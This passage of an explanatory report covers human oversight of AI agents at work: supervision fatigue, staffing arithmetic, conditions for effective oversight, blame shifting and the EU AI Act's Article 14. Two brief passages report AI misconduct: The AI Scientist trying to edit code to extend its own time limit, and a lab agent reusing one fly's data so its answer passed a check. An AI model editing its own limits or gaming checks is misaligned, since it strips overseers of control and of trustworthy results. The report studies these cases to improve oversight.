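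These comparisons can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. A company may give the most AI work to the people with the hardest jobs, who would be tired anyway, and people who already want to leave may be more willing to complain. Randomly assigning similar staff different amounts of checking could settle this. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, at a technology company with 200 employees. AI increased people's workload there, which later led to more burnout. Following people over time gives better evidence than asking them once, but this study covered only one company.

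Strain also varies by job. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that 26% of marketing staff and 18% of software developers in the BCG study had brain fry, compared with about 9% of managers and leaders. The rate may be lower for managers because they are used to directing work, or because they leave most of the checking to others. Among regular AI users in BCG's larger survey, however, 48% of leaders said that AI had increased their mental strain, compared with 37% of employees without managerial duties. The two surveys asked about different things, since strain can increase without exceeding what someone can cope with. Neither shows that managers find supervising AI easier.

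Strain doesn't necessarily make people dislike the work. In the same survey, 67% of regular users said they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI. The figure was 77% for leaders but 57% for employees without managerial duties, the group most likely to move from doing tasks to supervising them. The question covered every use of AI, so some respondents may have enjoyed uses other than supervision, such as writing emails faster.

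Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, tried to measure how much time the extra work takes. Their institute belongs to Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. They surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Respondents spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on what the report calls "botsitting":

- 2.3 hours giving AI systems background information
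- 2.2 hours supervising their output
- 1.7 hours finding and fixing problems, which people found the most exhausting
- 0.2 hours on other tasks, such as cleaning up and moving material between tools

People spent 37% of their time with AI on botsitting and 36% using it to produce work. Frequent botsitters were 73% more likely to be looking for another job.

Some botsitting is ordinary supervision, such as checking an important result or supplying knowledge the system lacked, although the name makes all this time sound wasted. People who reported that AI improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those with little benefit. The report attributes much of the burden to AI systems that lack information about the company. That may be right, but Glean has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells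 products that supply such information.

The hours are uncertain too. Respondents said AI automation saved them 11 hours a week. If they had not already subtracted the time they spent botsitting, the net saving would be 4.6 hours. Few people time themselves, and the developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The survey also reports that 69% of AI users sometimes pass on AI work they haven't checked, don't understand or can't stand behind. That figure overstates how many people skip the check, because the researchers also counted anyone who used an unapproved tool or blamed AI for their own mistake. A more relevant finding is that 41% had delivered work they couldn't explain if asked. These people are already responsible for AI output, but they don't usefully supervise it.

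### How many supervisors will companies need?

In BCG's larger survey, 47% of respondents agreed that their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI (30% disagreed), and 52% said they spent more time reviewing and correcting its output. But about two thirds of the respondents were managers or leaders, who make up a much smaller share of any workforce. A change in someone's role also doesn't create a job for anyone else. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a survey about ten common work activities, suggests that delegation is less widespread.

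Job advertisements and pay would be better evidence of demand than workers' descriptions of their roles. Advertisements can still mislead, because a company can add "directs AI agents" to the advertisement for an existing job. If companies hired more people for such work and paid them more than the old job paid, that would be a sign of real demand.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. They expected the largest cuts in service operations, supply chains and software engineering. Large job losses had not yet appeared in overall employment data, and companies may not make the cuts they expect.

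Whether supervisory jobs can replace the old ones depends on how fast demand for the work grows:

jobs afterwards = jobs before × growth in work / growth in work per person

Suppose a company has 100 developers, and agents let each of them complete twice as much work, even after accounting for the time spent checking it. If customers order 40% more, the company needs 70 developers. If they order twice as much, it needs all 100, and if they order three times as much, it needs 150. If better agents double each developer's capacity again, orders have to double again to keep the same number employed. Anything that lets one person supervise more agents therefore makes supervisors more productive, and it reduces the number needed unless demand grows as fast as their productivity.

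The evidence from software is ambiguous. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases grew much less than coding activity, so the growth in code is a poor measure of demand. But if human work limited the releases, developers' real capacity also grew much less than the code did.

A company can also lay people off and still lack good supervisors. Suppose it has 100 developers and needs only 70, all to supervise agents. If 60 can do this well, 50 want to, and ability and willingness are unrelated, only 30 have both. The company lays off 30 people and still has to fill 40 of the 70 jobs with people who lack the ability, the wish or both.

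People who expect the shift to succeed can answer that most of these problems come from how companies introduce AI. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) argues that people can achieve more as agents carry out tasks for them, and that employees are often ahead of organisations that haven't changed how they manage and measure work. Microsoft sells AI to those organisations, but BCG's survey gives its argument some support. In companies that redesigned their work around AI or used it to build new products, 68% of respondents enjoyed their work more, compared with 48% in companies that only gave employees AI tools. BCG's study of brain fry also found less of it where managers provided training and support.

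Better-run companies may have both happier staff and more ambitious AI projects, so redesign may not explain the whole difference. The argument for redesign is still convincing about strain and training, which employers can change. It is weakest on the number of jobs, because a redesign that makes supervising easier also lets each supervisor do more, and so saves jobs only if customers want much more of the work. Cheaper work can create demand that nobody planned for. A shop that would never have paid a developer to build a report for one warehouse may order ten when agents do most of the work.

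### When AI assigns the work

Software could also take over the supervising and leave people with some of the tasks. This already happens when software selects the statements that human fact-checkers judge, or when a Waymo vehicle sends a remote assistant a request for advice. In both cases, the person makes a judgment but doesn't set the goal or choose the task.

In Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), 61% of respondents said AI was more useful than their manager in daily work. But managers do much more than help with daily tasks. They also settle disputes and decide who gets promoted, for example. Only 29% of respondents were comfortable with AI being involved in decisions to fire people.

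Managers may instead hand part of their job to AI. Hinds and colleagues found that managers who got the most from AI gave it 32% more of their coordination work and used the freed time for coaching and mentoring. Managers would still be in charge of people, while software would keep track of who does what. But if coordination takes less of a manager's time, each manager can look after more people, and the company needs fewer managers.

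Wheeler's participants were cautious about letting AI lead. When they imagined a person and an AI system doing a task together, they rated how far the AI should take the lead at 2.65 out of 5 on average. They trusted such a team (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02), and about as much as a human worker (3.41). These answers cover everyday tasks as well as jobs, and employees may have little say in how their company arranges the work.

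AI is most likely to coordinate people where it can split a job into small parts and check each result. Agents can often do these parts themselves, so people would get the ones that need physical presence, a conversation or knowledge that nobody has written down. The developer at the online shop would still work with agents all day, but they would assign tasks to her. For example, an agent could take the ticket for the export button, give the programming to other agents and ask her to find out which columns the warehouse staff need.

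## Giving the supervisor authority, and deciding who is blamed

People who are able and willing to supervise an AI system also need the means to change what it does. Suppose the online shop has an agent decide 400 refund requests a day and names the customer-service manager as its supervisor. One morning the agent starts paying some refunds twice. Whether she can limit the loss depends on four conditions described in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026).

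| Condition | What the manager needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows the agent can treat two emails about one order as two requests. | She doesn't think to look for double refunds. |
| Observation | She sees each refund next to its order. | She sees only a daily total, which looks normal. |
| Control | She can cap refunds or cut off the agent's access to payments. | She can only ask it to be careful. |
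| Timely intervention | The payment system holds each refund for an hour. | The money has gone before she finds the mistake. |

Passi and Singh argue that stopping an agent in time depends on the other three conditions, since a pause button doesn't much help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the products they observed, builders gave most attention to intervention and sometimes to control. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving users a clear account of what an agent has done.

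Supervisors also need controls that the agent can't change. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### The right number from the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team wants to know whether scientists would accept how the agents work, so it examines records of what the agents did as well as their results.

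One task used videos of fruit flies taken while a small light went on and off. Software had already estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all the others. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

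Suppose five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average is 10, and an agent that measures only the third fly also gets 10. If it measures only the fastest fly in the next video, and the speeds are the same, its answer will be 60% too high. Checking the first answer would not have revealed this problem.

Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The agent had to compute the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise, apply a cutoff and match the result to a second file that showed when the fly was walking. Some programming languages start counting frames at zero and others at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame, even though the program runs normally and the graph looks plausible.

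The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick check for this kind of analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on his graph should too. But the lines would still alternate if they were shifted by one frame, so a made-up recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame would be a better test for that error.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before the run, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards, and each has its own difficulties.

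The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put in the instructions for steering. Short instructions left the agent to guess, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse with them. Detailed instructions made the run more expensive and risked giving away the part of the task the team wanted to test. An employer would be glad to give the agent detailed instructions, but somebody would have to write them.

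People monitoring an agent have to interpret a lot of information while it keeps working. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few signals that matter for the task, like Ryo's alternating lines, instead of a scrolling log of everything.

Auditing gives people more time, but they may need all of it. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking the agents to explain themselves would be quicker, but their explanations can be incomplete or wrong.

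Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them must share responsibility for oversight with the user. Builders could let people click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should decide who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and give those people time and training. Deployers should also secure the right to see a vendor's records after an incident.

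The laboratory evidence supports some of these claims better than others. A single case is enough to show that a correct answer can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens. The scientists were testing agents, so studying the records was their job, and office workers with a deadline would probably notice less. The fieldwork is weakest on monitoring because the team didn't watch agents continuously as they ran. Passi and Singh also interviewed builders and users elsewhere, but they didn't compare workplaces that share the duty with workplaces that leave it to the user.

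Their case for sharing therefore rests mainly on what each party can do. The customer-service manager can't add a refund log to software she didn't write, and she can't give herself more hours. This argument is convincing without fieldwork, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the builder, the shop and the manager could each have prevented a loss.

### The moral crumple zone

If an organisation names a supervisor but doesn't provide these conditions, she may still take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The supervisor absorbs the blame for a system she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation rather than her.

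One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information from the plant's instruments. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

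Rules can also shift blame onto people. Elish says that regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having failed in an accident like Air France 447, where much of the trouble arose in the handover.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public learned of the overdoses only after months of investigation, and she expects operators to get more of the blame when an accident makes news immediately. That is plausible, but a handful of well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Her article is about public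 perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### The Uber operator's guilty plea

Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Under the agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

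Much of this fits Elish's description, although she wrote before the plea. Uber's software had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also assigned Vasquez to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene, a task people do badly. Yet within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault.

But it would be wrong to treat Vasquez as a mere scapegoat. With a brake and a steering wheel, she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, but she was looking at her phone. Motor Authority reports that the National Transportation Safety Board considered her failure to monitor the road the main cause of the crash.

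The operator controlled the last few seconds, while Uber controlled the software, the brakes and the design of her job. We can blame her for looking away and also blame Uber for relying on her. Her plea settled only her own criminal case, and without a trial, no jury had to weigh her conduct against the company's. Uber's part matters more for preventing another crash, because punishing an operator doesn't fix the automatic brakes.

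### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is meant to secure some of these conditions. Its rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists among these the systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The employment systems include those for recruiting, monitoring, evaluating, promoting and dismissing people, and for allocating tasks, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

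An agent that edits the online shop's code would not normally belong on this list. Software that decides which developer gets which ticket might.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The table illustrates the required abilities with an invented system that ranks job applicants and rejects those with low scores.

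| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a hiring manager |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that it handles career breaks badly, and notices if it rejects everyone from one college. |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | She remembers that she may be following the ranking out of habit. |
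| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success in the job. |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She interviews an applicant whom the system ranked near the bottom. |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | She halts the automatic rejections without losing any applications. |

How much a provider must do depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and where people use it. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

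Article 14's list covers most of what Passi and Singh ask for, but the article sets no minimum time per case and doesn't protect an overseer who stops a system. The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance is probably the weakest, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, as the trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to spell out how providers can comply. Providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Employers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a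 much weaker duty than ensuring that an overseer can stop a system.

The delay has not satisfied critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) raises a different objection, that such rules can protect bad systems. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some give a person the final decision, and others require "meaningful" human review.

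He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly accuses many people of fraud. If a caseworker has to approve each accusation, the office can call the process safe, and it can blame the caseworker when an innocent person loses her benefits. The approval rule has then made the caseworker what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

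Evidence from other fields supports much of the first step. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. But people can improve on a machine when they are better at the task, as they were at identifying birds. Green's objection is therefore strongest when the overseer can't judge the case independently or doesn't have time to.

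Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it forces companies to pay for oversight they would otherwise skip. This argument has some merit, because a company may save money by dropping a worthwhile check. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so naming a supervisor on a form shouldn't be enough. But a regulator can confirm that a stop button exists far more easily than that anyone is paying attention. If inspectors accept the button as proof of oversight, the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone who approves everything.

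Nobody can yet say which effect will be larger, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Once they do, researchers could compare the staff time companies spend overseeing hiring software with the time they spend overseeing similar software that the Act doesn't cover.

Green would still have people take part in decisions, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the system. Doing this for every office tool would be slow, but the demand for evidence answers both sides. A company that has to show that its reviewers catch errors must either pay for good reviewing or admit that nobody can oversee the system.

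### A test of real oversight

An organisation can get some of that evidence by checking four things.

| What to check | Oversight is probably real if | It is probably a formality if |
|---|---|---|
| Override records | Reviewers correct most known errors and leave most correct decisions alone. | The company counts approvals but not whether they were right. |
| Time per case | Staff have as long as a careful check takes. | The caseload allows only a fraction of that time. |
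| Power to stop | The supervisor can halt the system by herself, and has done so in a drill. | She has to find someone else to do it. |
| Protection | People have stopped the system over false alarms without suffering for it. | Only those who turn out to be right escape criticism. |

Override records are useful only with an independent check of who was right. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 20. One corrects 15 errors and spoils five good decisions, which leaves ten wrong. The other corrects one error and spoils 19 good decisions, which leaves 38 wrong, almost twice as many as if she had done nothing. Their override rates are identical, so the rates can't show which reviewer did better. The evidence for this item is good, because in experiments with known answers, testers approved planted dangerous commands and recruiters overruled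 an AI system that was more accurate than they were.

The organisation can find out how much time a case needs by having an experienced person check a sample thoroughly. If a file takes 20 minutes and 60 arrive each day, reviewing them takes 20 hours a day, or almost three people working seven hours each. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's warning that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Written comments dropped at the software company where reviewers' workload doubled, which fits his warning, although some of the extra changes may not have needed a comment. Having enough time doesn't guarantee careful review, since the physicians in Pakistan accepted wrong advice even with more than 12 minutes per case.

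A drill is the simplest way to test whether a supervisor can stop the system. If the customer-service manager needs three hours to find someone in IT who can switch off the refund agent, the agent will decide about 150 more requests in that time, assuming an eight-hour working day. The support for this item comes from accidents, not experiments. Elish says the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. A stop button would not have helped Vasquez before she looked up, so a drill should also test whether the supervisor notices the problem.

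There is the least direct evidence for protecting people. Elish cites accounts suggesting that the management climate at Three Mile Island may have discouraged operators from raising safety concerns. Junior staff in many workplaces also hesitate to challenge senior colleagues. Neither observation proves that protecting people leads to better decisions about when to stop an AI system.

The reasoning is still strong, because most justified stops may turn out to be false alarms. Suppose the shop loses two hours of work when the manager stops an agent, and 100 hours when a serious mistake gets through. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a mistake is above 2%. If she stops the agent each time she puts the chance at 5%, and she judges it correctly, 19 of every 20 stops will be unnecessary. A company that counts those 19 against her teaches her to wait until she is certain, and by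 then the refunds may have gone out.
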